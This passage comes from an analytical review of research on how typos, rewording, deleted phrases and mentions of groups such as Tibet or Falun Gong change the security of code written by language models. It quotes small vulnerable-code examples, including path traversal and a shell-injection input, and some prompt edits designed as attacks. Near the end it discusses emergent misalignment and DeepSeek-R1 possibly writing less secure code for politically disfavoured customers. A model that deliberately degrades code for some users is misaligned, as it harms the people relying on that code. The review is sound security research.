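for member in archive:
    if not is_inside(folder, member.name):
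        raise Exception("unsafe path")
archive.extractall(folder)
```

Sternfeld and colleagues then changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the description. The new program checks that the archive and the folder exist but no longer checks the names inside the archive, so an entry called `../../etc/passwd` is written outside the folder.

This edit is clearly superficial, since the word is still readable and the prompt repeats the same condition correctly a few lines later. It is less convincing as an imitation of a typing error, because V is four keys away from the comma on an English keyboard and also needs the shift key.

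The "secure" version is only partly secure because its check compares the two paths character by character. If the folder is `/home/ann/out`, the check also accepts a file bound for a different folder, `/home/ann/out-old`. The program still passed CWEval's security test. The edit made the code worse by removing this partial defence.

In the next example, the prompt asks for a C++ function that lists the contents of a directory. Sternfeld and colleagues changed "path" to "LotY" in the phrase "user-provided directory path". Before the edit, Qwen3-Coder passed the directory to the `ls` program as a separate argument. After the edit, it inserted the directory into a shell command, so an attacker who enters `tmp && echo hacked!` can run their own commands.

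Sternfeld and colleagues say this happened because the edit removed the cue that the path is untrusted. I don't find that convincing, because "user-provided" still appears right before the damaged word and again in the parameter's description. The edit is superficial, and the model had all the information it needed to write the safe version.

One of the other two examples is the prompt described earlier, in which a function joins a subdomain to `example.com`. With the prompt intact, Qwen3-Coder's C program checked each character of the subdomain. At the positions of the example addresses, at least 70% of edits changed the verdict, and the check disappeared. Without it, the input `attacker.net/` produces `https://attacker.net/.example.com`, which leads to the attacker's site. This is server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which an attacker gets a program to contact a server the attacker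 chooses. As noted earlier, though, a wrong letter in only one of the example addresses is not a superficial edit.

In the last example, the edits made the code safer. The task is to build a web address from a base address and a user ID, and the prompt's sample input and output both contain the ID `aBc123`. Qwen3-Coder's original Python program didn't check the ID. Editing either copy of `aBc123`, or either mention of "user ID" in the description, usually led the model to add a check that the ID contains only letters and digits. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on its pretraining when an essential part of the prompt is damaged, though they didn't test this.

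Misspelling "user ID" is a superficial edit because the list of arguments still contains the correct name, but changing one copy of `aBc123` is more than superficial because the example's output no longer matches its input. The current totals probably overstate how often a purely superficial edit matters, so it would help to also report results without any edits to example values.

### How much could be chance?

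Even at temperature zero, small differences in how graphics processors round numbers can change a model's output. Sternfeld and colleagues checked this by generating three programs for each unedited prompt. The verdicts on the three programs differed for only 2 of the 324 combinations of prompt and model.

Two odd verdicts among 972 programs is a low rate, about 0.2%, but the experiment has thousands of chances to pick up noise. If this noise were spread evenly over the prompts, 2,000 runs of the same unedited prompt would give about four changed verdicts. A count of tasks with at least one effective edit therefore gives very little information. The threshold of 10 is probably high enough to exclude most noise, and the threshold of 50 is much safer.

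Sternfeld and colleagues also repeated the experiment at temperature 0.8 and used Fisher's exact test to compare how many programs passed with the original and edited prompts. With ten programs per prompt, a drop from ten passes to five gives *p* = 0.03, while a drop from ten to six gives *p* = 0.09.

To account for the huge number of comparisons, the researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction within each combination of model, language and measure. This method ranks the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank *k* at which the *p*-value is no greater than 0.05 × *k*/*m*. The first *k* results count as significant. On average, no more than about 5% of them should be false alarms, whereas the Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one.

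Significant effects remained in every model and language, and for roughly as many weakness types on the secure-and-functional measure as on functionality alone. This is the best evidence in the paper that the edits have a real effect. With only ten programs per prompt, the edits that passed the test must mostly have caused large shifts. A remaining weakness is that all edited versions of a task share the same control, so if the unedited prompt happened to do unusually well in its ten runs, many edits to it would look harmful at once.

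### Typing errors and working code

Researchers studied how prompt edits affect whether code works before they studied how those edits affect its security. In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) applied more than 30 kinds of edit, including typing errors and format changes, to short Python problems. Rabbi and colleagues extended these tests to Java, C++ and JavaScript. In one of their examples, a model wrote a correct function when its name was `greatestCommonDivisor` but a wrong one when a single letter was changed to make it `grewtestCommonDivisor`.

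The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers score the models. ReCode credits a model with a problem only if it solves every edited version. It uses ten kinds of edits to the problem description, with five random versions of each. Under this rule, these edits lowered the score of CodeGen, a 16-billion-parameter model, from 30.5% to 12.8% on HumanEval's 164 short problems.

In *NLPerturbator* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), neighbouring-key typing errors lowered the average score of six models from 31.8% to 30.1% on HumanEval and from 47.1% to 45.7% on a second set of problems.

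These findings are compatible. If each edit had an independent 2% chance of breaking a correct program, 50 edits would break about 64% of programs at least once. Sternfeld and colleagues' count of affected weakness types similarly tends to rise with the number of edits, because each edit gives a task another chance to reach the threshold. The average is more useful for someone who writes one prompt with one mistake.

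Chen and colleagues also asked programmers and researchers which errors were realistic. Of the 52 with experience of generating code, more than 70% said that random character replacement would not occur in practice, so Chen and colleagues dropped it from their tests. Sternfeld and colleagues, however, based two of their three kinds of edit on it. Their experiment is a good test of whether models are sensitive to meaningless changes, but it is less informative about the effects of ordinary typing errors.

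In *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 12,834 edited prompts on five small models, generating ten programs per prompt at temperature 0.8. They found that typing errors in variable names sometimes improved the results. But one of their measures partly reflects chance, because it averages the size of the change in the number of correct programs regardless of direction. If a model solves a problem half the time, two batches of ten programs from the same unedited prompt will differ by about 1.8 correct programs on average.

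*Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2026) found that typing errors in a prompt changed the generated code more than synonyms or paraphrases did. The study compared the structure of programs but did not test whether they worked. The code changed least on well-known problems that the models had probably seen in training. On new, open-ended tasks, similarity to the original code fell below 0.5 (where 1 means identical) after changes to only 10% of the prompt. Some random variation remained even at temperature zero, where two of the four models gave noticeably different code for identical prompts.

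### Longer descriptions

Most of the early experiments used very short prompts. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, compared HumanEval with LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems with full descriptions, input limits, format rules and several examples. Typing errors and formatting noise lowered the average score of ten models by 1.5 percentage points on HumanEval and by 0.4 on LiveCodeBench.

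The difference between the two benchmarks was greater for stronger edits. Vaguer wording lowered scores by 7.1 points on HumanEval and 0.2 on LiveCodeBench. Deleting a requirement, which is not a superficial change, lowered them by 11.8 and 0.9. Akli and colleagues think the longer prompts make the edits less harmful because they give the same information in several places.

Many verdicts on individual problems changed, even though the overall solve rate barely changed. With vaguer wording, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 52 LiveCodeBench problems that it had failed before and failed 64 that it had solved. Across the ten models, an average of 41 problems went from failed to solved after the edits, and 43 went from solved to failed.

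CWEval's prompts are short, like HumanEval's, so they may be the kind in which errors do the most damage. But I'm not sure longer descriptions would protect security as well as they protect functionality, because a detailed specification repeats what the program has to do but may never mention what would make it secure. In the C++ example, the prompt described the path as user-provided twice, and the model still wrote the vulnerable version after one word changed.

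The effect of a small edit also depends on the difficulty of the task. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) looked for the smallest change in wording that makes a model produce incorrect code. Smaller changes were enough for complex tasks and for advanced topics such as multi-threading, where a program does several things at once. They used old models, including Codex and Llama 2, so the exact sizes of these changes are a poor guide to current models.

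### Are stronger models steadier?

Of the three main models Sternfeld and colleagues tested, Qwen3-Coder had the highest secure-and-functional rate in every language, and its rate fell the least when they edited the prompts. It was also the smallest of the three, so greater size does not explain its robustness.

A further test with two other models gave the opposite result. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B was generally more sensitive than Qwen2.5-Coder, which has only 3 billion parameters. Sternfeld and colleagues note that the smaller model wrote fewer secure programs to begin with. This left fewer programs that could become insecure, which partly explains why they saw few security changes.

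Older comparisons also rank models differently depending on how robustness is measured. In ReCode, the average share of problems that CodeGen solved under the worst edit rose from 17.4% to 21.7% as the model grew from 2 to 16 billion parameters. But the share of problems on which some edit changed whether the model's answer was correct also rose, from 27.9% to 35.9%.

The gpt-oss result also calls for caution because the model scored oddly low in Go for its size. It passed only 2 of 19 tasks on the unedited prompts, while the small model passed 4. gpt-oss is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and Santos de Moura and colleagues found CWEval's standard limit of 2,048 tokens too short for such models. If gpt-oss ran under that limit, some of its answers may have been cut off and counted as failures, and an edit could change the verdict just by making the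 reasoning longer or shorter.

The strongest models in these experiments on typing errors are GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both already well behind the frontier. Akli and colleagues tested them for functionality only. With typing errors and formatting noise in the prompts, GPT-5-mini lost 3.0 points on HumanEval and gained 0.7 on LiveCodeBench, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost nothing on HumanEval and 0.4 points on LiveCodeBench.

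Newer models still have security failures that a typing error could affect. On unedited CWEval prompts, Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs and 28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's worked but were vulnerable. The gap between programs that worked and programs that were also secure shrank when each model had 50 attempts, so for some tasks a model writes both secure and vulnerable programs from the same prompt. A small edit seems most likely to make a difference on those tasks.

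Sternfeld and colleagues left out the leading closed models because of the cost and because they needed access to internal activations. Only their analysis of the activations requires that access, so a researcher could measure the effect of typing errors on closed models through an ordinary paid interface. The researcher could take a few dozen realistic errors per prompt, keep the ones that leave the task unchanged, and run each version many times. Coding agents need a separate test because they also read project files and run tests, so the typed request is only a small part of what they work from.

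## Rewording, sentence structure and comment style

An edit to a prompt may change only its wording or also change what the program has to do, however many words it affects. Researchers have tested both kinds of edit, often in the same experiment, so isolating the effect of wording on security means separating their results.

### Deleting one phrase at a time

In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) deleted one grammatical phrase at a time from 150 requests for code. The requests come from LLMSecEval, a public collection built around MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. They describe tasks in ordinary English, leave a blank for the name of the programming language, and contain no explicit security instructions.

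A parser (software that analyses grammar) turned each sentence into a tree. Each branch covers a run of neighbouring words called a constituent, such as "the file" (a noun phrase) or "if the file exists" (a subordinate clause). Removing the constituents one by one gave 4,320 shortened requests, about 29 for each original. Filling the language gap in each with C, Java and Python produced 12,960 variants. Three open models (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4 and Athene-V2 72B) each wrote one program for every variant and every original, 40,230 programs in total.

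CodeQL then scanned the programs, and any program in which it found a flaw counted as vulnerable. The researchers did not test whether the programs did what the requests asked. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of programs that were vulnerable, first for the unedited requests and then for the shortened ones.

| Language | Qwen 2.5 | Phi-4 | Athene-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.4 / 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.5 | 1.4 / 0.5 |
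| Java | 10.1 / 10.1 | 9.2 / 8.4 | 5.5 / 9.7 |
| Python | 40.7 / 45.5 | 38.0 / 45.2 | 37.3 / 39.1 |

Cicalese and colleagues conclude that most deletions are neutral for security. They also describe the Python variants as safer than the originals, but their table shows the opposite, with rises of 2 to 7 points. Each model wrote only 150 Python programs from unedited requests, so the margin of error is about 8 points either way, and none of these rises is convincing by itself.

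### Which deletions are superficial?

If the request "delete the file that the user names, but only if the user owns it" loses its last clause, a program that deletes anybody's file fully satisfies it. Removing the clause makes more programs correct, so the edit isn't superficial, and a model that then leaves out the ownership check wasn't given that requirement. Cicalese and colleagues count guards such as "only if" and "unless" among the phrases that programmers should keep. That is good advice about writing requirements, but it is little help in judging how sensitive models are to wording.

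Other deletions remove almost no meaning. Without "which", "a page which lists the orders" becomes "a page lists the orders", which is ungrammatical but still clear. Deleting only the word "when" or "how" often has the same effect. These deletions are the closest the experiment comes to superficial edits, yet they were associated with some of the highest vulnerability rates. The next table gives the Python results. The numbers in brackets are risk ratios, which divide a group's vulnerability rate by the rate for all the other variants. They are shown where the difference was statistically significant.

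| Deleted text | Qwen 2.5 | Phi-4 | Athene-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the second sentence | 57% (1.28) | 55% (1.25) | 49% (1.30) |
| Part of the third sentence | 70% (1.64) | 72% (1.71) | 69% (1.90) |
| Part of the fourth sentence | 75% (1.71) | 71% (1.63) | 67% (1.78) |
| Part of the fifth sentence | 85% (1.89) | 80% (1.80) | 71% (1.84) |
| Part of the sixth sentence | 100% (2.21) | 100% (2.22) | 86% (2.22) |
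| "When", "how" and similar | 85% (1.88) | 78% (1.73) | 70% (1.80) |
| "Which", "who" and similar | 55% | 57% | 47% |
| Adjective phrase | 54% | 54% | 44% |
| Subordinate clause | 51% | 52% | 43% |
| Verb phrase | 50% (1.12) | 51% (1.15) | not listed |

Each ratio compares a group with the other variants, not with the unedited requests that the group came from. Only long requests have a sixth sentence, so the apparently large effects, particularly for the later sentences, may partly reflect differences between long and short requests.

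Risk can appear to rise with the position of a deletion even when deletions have no effect, because only longer requests have later sentences. Suppose a one-sentence request always leads to secure code, a six-sentence request always leads to vulnerable code, and researchers make ten deletions in each sentence. Half of the programs are then vulnerable after a deletion in the first sentence, and all of them are vulnerable after a deletion in any later sentence.

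The real data seem to follow this pattern. Judging by the published percentages, about 3,000 of the 4,320 deletions fall in first sentences and only 22 in sixth sentences. After first-sentence deletions, the Python vulnerability rates come to roughly 36% for Qwen, 36% for Phi-4 and 30% for Athene, all lower than for the unedited requests. It seems more likely that the longer requests describe tasks in which CodeQL finds more flaws, whatever the wording, than that cutting words from the first sentence makes code safer.

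Java shows the reverse pattern. Deleting the first sentence is the risky change there, with ratios of 1.61, 2.31 and 1.69, even though the deletions are the same as in Python. Cicalese and colleagues suggest that the opening sentence establishes the task while later sentences set its security limits, and that Java code depends more on the opening sentence and Python code more on the later ones. But the same reversal would appear if CodeQL flagged different tasks in the two languages.

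Deletion size was the weakest of the three predictors. This is further evidence against lost information as the main cause, because removing a whole clause loses more information than removing a word and so should do more harm. Whole-clause deletions had a significant effect only for Qwen in Python, with a ratio of 1.32.

The results for "when" and "how" are based on 27 deletions, and the requests that contain such words may have produced vulnerable programs even before the words were deleted. For verb phrases, Cicalese and colleagues point to verbs such as "sanitize" and "validate", but these should be rare in a collection without explicit security instructions.

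The researchers also left out significant ratios below 1 because, they said, these show no added risk. Some groups must fall below average when each is compared with the rest, so this omission means readers see only the deletions that look harmful. To check whether chance explained the results, the researchers reran 109 originals and 353 variants, generating three programs for each, and found the same trends. This makes random generation an unlikely explanation, but rerunning the prompts doesn't remove the difference between long and short requests. Comparing each variant with its own original would resolve this, and the researchers have published the data needed to do it.

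The overall average rate for Python rose by no more than 7 points, even though the deletions included guards and conditions. Edits that keep the whole meaning should have a smaller effect.

### Vague requests and reworded requests

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, tested missing information and changed wording separately. They use the term "normativity" for a prompt's quality as a specification, which depends on how clear its goal is, how complete its information is, and whether its parts are consistent. They define four levels, each with an imagined author:

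- Level 0, an expert engineer, gives a precise and complete description.
- Level 1, an intermediate developer, gives the main steps but only sketches some edge cases.
- Level 2, a junior programmer, leaves out data types, parameter validation and error handling.
- Level 3, a novice, states only the business need, sometimes with contradictions.

The researchers wrote 165 tasks, five for each of 33 CWEs, and worded each one at all four levels. Each task asks for a single Python function. The prompts have similar lengths and never mention security. Ten models wrote the code, ranging from the small CodeQwen1.5-7B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The vulnerability rates cover only programs that worked.

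Wang and colleagues then made two more versions of every prompt, keeping its meaning and its level. One version uses synonyms and restructured sentences. The other reorders the requirements and adds linking phrases. A language model helped write these versions, and experts reviewed them.

The paper gives vulnerability rates for eight broad categories of weakness. The table below averages the categories with equal weight.

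| Level | Original wording | Synonyms and new sentences | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expert) | 18.6% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| 1 (intermediate) | 21.3% | 21.4% | 20.6% |
| 2 (junior) | 23.0% | 23.6% | 24.9% |
| 3 (novice) | 33.8% | 33.2% | 33.5% |

The vulnerability rate is 14 to 15 points higher for the novice's prompt than for the expert's in every column. Neither rewording changes the rate by more than 1.8 points within a row. This is the best evidence so far that rewording can leave an average vulnerability rate almost unchanged.

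More programs satisfy the vaguer prompts, so the rise from level 0 to level 3 is not an effect of superficial changes. Some of the missing details also overlap with what the security check tests. A level 0 prompt for a task about exceptional conditions (CWE-703) can describe how to handle errors, which is close to asking for code without the flaw, even if it never uses the word "security". The rate rises from 23% to 59% for these tasks and from 14% to 50% for access control tasks (CWE-284). These two categories account for 59% of the total rise.

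Injection flaws behave differently. The rates for CWE-707, the category that includes them, are 31%, 33%, 27% and 31% at the four levels, so a more complete prompt gave no consistent protection. Wang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the simplest way to follow a clear instruction is often to join strings, which is insecure.

Rewording changes the rates for individual categories more than the overall average. At level 0, synonyms and new sentences raised the rate for flaws in handling resources (CWE-664) from 18.4% to 23.7%. At level 3, reordering lowered the rate for exceptional-condition flaws from 58.6% to 53.0%, the largest change of all. Across the eight categories, four levels and two rewordings, the rate rose in 35 of the 64 comparisons and fell in 29, so the changes mostly cancel out.

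Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs of the original prompts for comparison, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. This doesn't weaken the evidence that the average is stable, because any real effect of wording would also have to be small. However, averaging over ten models could hide a model whose results change a lot with wording.

The security check is a greater concern. The main check compared each program with an expert's template for the task. A second analysis, in which three models voted on each program, found the same rise from level 0 to level 3, but two of those models, GPT-4o and Grok-3, were also being tested. The rise held at several temperatures for the two models the researchers tried, and it broadly held in Java and C++.

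### Comments written as a beginner's questions

A model trained specifically to write secure code might be expected to ignore the style of a comment. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested three methods of making models write safer code:

- SVEN leaves the model itself unchanged. It adds a learned sequence of numbers in front of the prompt, which pushes the model's choice of tokens towards secure code.
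- SafeCoder trains the model further, on 465 security examples mixed with ordinary instructions.
- PromSec runs a loop around GPT-3.5 Turbo. A static analyser checks the model's program, a second neural network repairs any flaws, and the system turns the repaired program into a better prompt. The loop stops when the analyser finds nothing or after a set number of rounds.

Some of the edits in this study ask for insecure code or reverse a safety comment, for example by telling the model to disable input validation. These edits are attacks, so their results don't show how style affects security.

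An edit called StudentStyle mixes a change of tone with a change of content. It replaces a comment with a question in a beginner's voice. In one published example, the question is "Could you show me how to complete this function", followed by the same steps as in the original comment. But GPT-4o, which wrote the questions, was instructed to request, openly or implicitly, behaviour that would lead to the vulnerability.

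Two other edits give a cleaner comparison. SparseComment removes all comments except one. SparseQuestion does the same and rephrases the remaining comment as a short question, and GPT-4o's instructions for this step do not mention security. The difference between the two shows the effect of the question form alone. With SafeCoder, CodeQL gave these results:

| Prompt | Programs judged secure |
|---|---|
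| Unedited | 89.0% |
| One comment left (SparseComment) | 86.8% |
| One comment left, as a question (SparseQuestion) | 86.4% |
| Beginner's question (StudentStyle) | 86.3% |

Turning the comment into a question lowered the rate by 0.4 points. Removing the other comments lowered it by 2.2, but some of those comments may have carried information. For SVEN, the unedited rate was 93.7%. SparseQuestion lowered it by about 2 points, and StudentStyle, which was written under instructions to invite the flaw, lowered it by about 9.

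With another random seed, SVEN and SafeCoder would produce other programs and slightly different rates, so a gap of 0.4 points could easily vanish. Tessa and colleagues treat the results for these models as free of random variation because a fixed seed makes them produce the same programs every time, but fixing the seed only makes one random draw repeatable.

PromSec's score rose after all nine edits, from 88% to between 90% and 98%. Adding 200 lines of unused code gave the best result. Tessa and colleagues think that messier input triggers more rounds of repair. The increase may instead be due to chance, as may Copilot's low control rate. PromSec wrote only one program per prompt, so an unusually low score on the unedited prompts would make every edit look helpful. Bandit was also the only security check, and PromSec's programs had a problem that Bandit cannot detect.

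### "Secure" programs that don't work

Tessa and colleagues next ran all three methods on CodeSecEval, a benchmark that tests code for both function and security. SVEN returned nothing for 21% of all the programs requested, and SafeCoder returned nothing for 27%.

| Result | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL finds no flaw | 66.3 | 64.8 | 98.5 |
| Bandit finds no flaw | 61.2 | 54.6 | 80.7 |
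| Program does not work | 46.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |
| Program passes the functional and security tests | 5.8 | 3.0 | 13.3 |

According to the paper's summary, static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. This ratio overstates their failure because it counts broken programs as well as missed flaws, and static analysers aren't meant to check whether a program works.

CodeQL still passed a strikingly large number of broken programs. It passed 98.5% of PromSec's programs as secure, but only 40% of PromSec's programs worked, so at least 59% of those it passed were broken. The same calculation gives at least 50% for SVEN and 44% for SafeCoder. One PromSec program crashed because it called a method that did not exist on the object it received, yet CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all classified it as secure.

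With PromSec, the StudentStyle edit raised the share of broken programs from 60% to 76% and lowered the secure-and-functional rate from 13.3% to 4.8%. CodeQL's pass rate rose from 98.5% to 99.6%, so judged by CodeQL alone, the edit would appear to improve security.

Missing programs can also make pass rates misleading. StudentStyle lowered SVEN's CodeQL pass rate from 66.3% to 49.6%, but this was because SVEN returned far fewer programs. Among the programs it returned, the pass rate rose from about 84% to 89%. In the tests, however, the secure-and-functional rate fell from 5.8% to 2.1% for SVEN and from 3.0% to 1.3% for SafeCoder.

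(Tessa and colleagues also publish a combined score that is supposed to require a pass from every analyser and every test. It comes out higher than the pass rate on the tests alone, which is impossible under that rule, so the test results are the safer ones to use.)

These tests covered only one of the three comment edits, StudentStyle. SparseQuestion is the better test of style, but its results come only from CodeQL.

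### Unstable programs and stable averages

So far, rewording prompts has hardly changed the average security of the generated code, but it can change the security of individual programs, even with newer models. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models build web applications, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model received 25 requests in five wordings, the original and four paraphrases. The researchers scanned the code for flaws with two static analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, and matched each flaw to a feature of the application. A missing limit on login attempts would be one such flaw.

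Most of the specific findings they recorded appeared under only one of the five wordings of a request. The average share that appeared under more than one wording was 23% for GPT-5.2 and 21% for Claude 4.5 Opus, and it ranged from 12% for Grok to 36% for Composer, a model from the coding company Cursor.

Wording may not be the reason, because some paraphrases also dropped part of the task. In the published example, one paraphrase omits the text editing and resource tree management requested in the original, so a flaw in those features has little chance to recur. More importantly, Kordonsky and colleagues did not run the same wording five times for comparison.

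Chance alone could give similar numbers. If a finding has a 10% probability of appearing in any program, whatever the wording, it has a 41% probability (1 − 0.9⁵) of appearing at least once in five programs and an 8% probability of appearing more than once. Only 20% of the findings that appear at all would recur, which is close to the results for GPT-5.2 and Claude.

The effects of the single-character edits that Sternfeld and colleagues tested at temperature zero are easier to distinguish from chance. But some edits led the model to leave out a security check and others led it to add one, and nobody could have predicted which would happen from the edit itself.

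If rewording works in the same way, it acts much like a fresh random draw, which can change many verdicts without moving the average. Wang and colleagues' original prompts (level 0) had a vulnerability rate of 18.6%. If every rewording amounted to an independent draw at that rate, up to 2 × 0.186 × 0.814, or 30%, of the programs would change their verdict. The actual average moved by 0.6 points. The paper doesn't report how many programs flipped, so 30% only illustrates how many could change while the average stays steady. The true share would be lower wherever a model nearly always writes the same kind of code for a task. Akli and colleagues observed this kind of turnover directly, but they measured whether the code worked, not whether it was secure.

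This means that a programmer who rephrases a request in the hope of safer code is mostly just getting another random sample, whereas adding a missing requirement can make safer code more likely. One phrasing could still be reliably worse than another on particular tasks. Sternfeld and colleagues found such cases for damaged words, but the studies of rewording report averages over many tasks, which would hardly show a reliable effect on a few of them.

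## Names, places and groups mentioned in the prompt

Rewording a prompt makes some programs safer and others less safe, and these changes mostly cancel out. Names might have a more consistent effect. If a model has learned to associate an author, a country or a religious group with something bad, mentioning it might affect many programs in the same way and shift the vulnerability rate. The Copilot experiment tested this with one famous and one obscure author, but there was too little data to tell whether the names had an effect. In later experiments, researchers told models which organisation would use the code or who was asking for it. The best known of these experiments tested a Chinese model with prompts mentioning places and groups that are politically sensitive in China.

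### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download, in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike measured how the security of the model's code changed with the customer mentioned in the prompt.

The researchers described the customer in the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. The system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", followed by a context (such as "for a financial institution"), a place or group (such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China bans), or both. They paired each of 121 combinations with each of 50 coding tasks and ran each prompt five times, which gave 30,250 responses per model.

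CrowdStrike lists 25 contexts and nine places or groups, counting "none" in each list. Pairing every context with every place or group would give 225 combinations rather than 121. The total would be 121 if the 13 named organisations appeared alone and the other 12 contexts each appeared with all nine places and groups (13 + 12 × 9 = 121). One of the 121 would then be the plain prompt with nothing added.

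A model judge scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a person scored 85 of the responses the same way, and the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

With the plain prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. When the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. This is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%".

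### How strong is the Tibet result?

Each combination has 250 programs (50 tasks, five runs each), and 27.2% is exactly 68 of 250. If the plain prompt also had 250, the usual test for comparing two rates gives

*z* = (0.272 − 0.190) / √(0.231 × 0.769 × 2/250) ≈ 2.2,

where 0.231 is the average of the two rates. This corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.03. For a single comparison planned in advance, that would be modest evidence of an effect.

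CrowdStrike had 120 combinations to compare with the plain prompt, and the one in the headline was not chosen at random. CrowdStrike says in its post that politically sensitive topics raise the rate "by up to 50%", so the Tibetan control system was apparently the worst of the sensitive combinations. The highest of many noisy results usually reflects bad luck as well as a high true rate, so a repeat would probably give a lower figure.

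Chance could explain the headline figure. Six of the places and groups are sensitive in China, which makes 72 combinations if the layout above is right. If all 72 had the same true rate, a rough calculation suggests that at least one would reach 27.2% by chance about 7% of the time if that rate was 19%, and more than half the time if it was 21%. A sample of 250 programs can't distinguish a true rate of 19% from one of 21%, so the baseline could have been measured slightly too low and the 27.2% combination slightly too high.

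These calculations treat the programs as independent, although they all come from the same 50 tasks. If most tasks nearly always produce secure code or nearly always produce vulnerable code, the rates are less noisy than the formula assumes, and comparing results task by task might give stronger evidence.

The comparison is also weakened because the Tibetan prompt mentions an industrial control system and the plain one does not. Some results that CrowdStrike had shared with the *Washington Post* in September 2025 include a closer comparison. According to TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*, 22.8% of programs for industrial control systems had flaws when the prompt named no group. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives the rate when the prompt named the Islamic State.

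| Addition to the prompt | Vulnerable programs | Difference from the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | +3.8 points |
| Industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% | +8.2 points |
| Industrial control system, Islamic State | 42.1% | +23.1 points |

If the September and November figures come from the same experiment, nearly half of the 8.2-point difference appeared when the prompt mentioned the control system, and mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 points. With 250 programs in each group, a 4.4-point difference has a *p*-value of about 0.26. The mention of Tibet is the only superficial part of the edit, because a control system runs machinery and may need stricter protection than other software.

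The result for the Islamic State is much stronger, though harder to interpret. No whole number of programs out of 250 gives 42.1%, so CrowdStrike must have left some responses out. These were probably refusals, since Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek refused 61% of requests on behalf of the Islamic State. That would leave about 97 programs, and the difference from 22.8% would have a *p*-value of roughly 0.0003, which would only narrowly remain significant after correction for 120 comparisons.

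Refusals can raise a model's vulnerability rate without making any program less secure. Suppose a model writes 50 programs for easy tasks and 50 for hard tasks, and 10% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones are vulnerable. The overall rate is 20%. If the model refuses 45 of the easy requests, the rate among the remaining programs rises to 28%. This problem affects the results for prompts about the Falun Gong, because DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of them.

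### The results CrowdStrike did not publish

The post gives no table of results for the 121 combinations. It says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs (a mainly Muslim people in western China) and Tibet led to "significantly less secure code", but it doesn't name the statistical test or say whether the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. It also leaves out the full list of tasks, the judge's instructions and the score at which a program counted as vulnerable.

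Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter on the legal and policy site Lawfare, suspected CrowdStrike of picking out its worst results. Uren noted that CrowdStrike's post gives a rate for control systems in Tibet but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other contexts, and assumed that the missing rates were not as bad.

Reporting averages over all contexts would address much of this criticism. "Based in Tibet" probably appeared with 12 contexts, which gives 3,000 programs to compare with 3,000 from prompts that named no place. A comparison of that size would usually detect a shift of three percentage points. CrowdStrike may well have strong evidence of this kind, since it says that several additions had significant effects, but readers can't check it.

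The post relies instead on two examples. In one, the model wrote a secure PHP program for processing PayPal notifications, but wrote a much worse one when the prompt said the customer was a financial institution in Tibet. The second program contained hard-coded secrets and wasn't even valid PHP. One pair of programs is weak evidence, since the difference could be due to chance.

In the other example, the researchers repeatedly asked for a website for a Uyghur group, using a longer prompt with several sensitive terms. Every version had severe flaws, and 35% hashed passwords weakly or not at all. In the version the post describes in detail, anybody could open the administrator's page without logging in. CrowdStrike says that websites for a football fan club had less serious flaws, but gives no numbers.

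### Emergent misalignment as a possible cause

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to explain its results, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow subject makes it behave badly on others. The term comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming.

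Chinese regulations require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training DeepSeek-R1 to meet this requirement may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative things. The model may then behave negatively in general when those words appear in a prompt, including by writing worse code.

CrowdStrike did not test this conjecture. Results from Western models would be a good first test, because if those models also write worse code when the prompt mentions Tibet, Chinese political training can't be the main reason. CrowdStrike ran the same experiment on several other models, but published only their rates for the plain prompt. The Islamic State result fits poorly with an explanation specific to Chinese politics, because Western companies also train their models not to help terrorists.

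CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training an existing Llama model on DeepSeek-R1's responses, and says that its biases were often more extreme. This is more favourable to the conjecture, since a learned association could spread through such training, but the post again gives no figures.

### A failed replication

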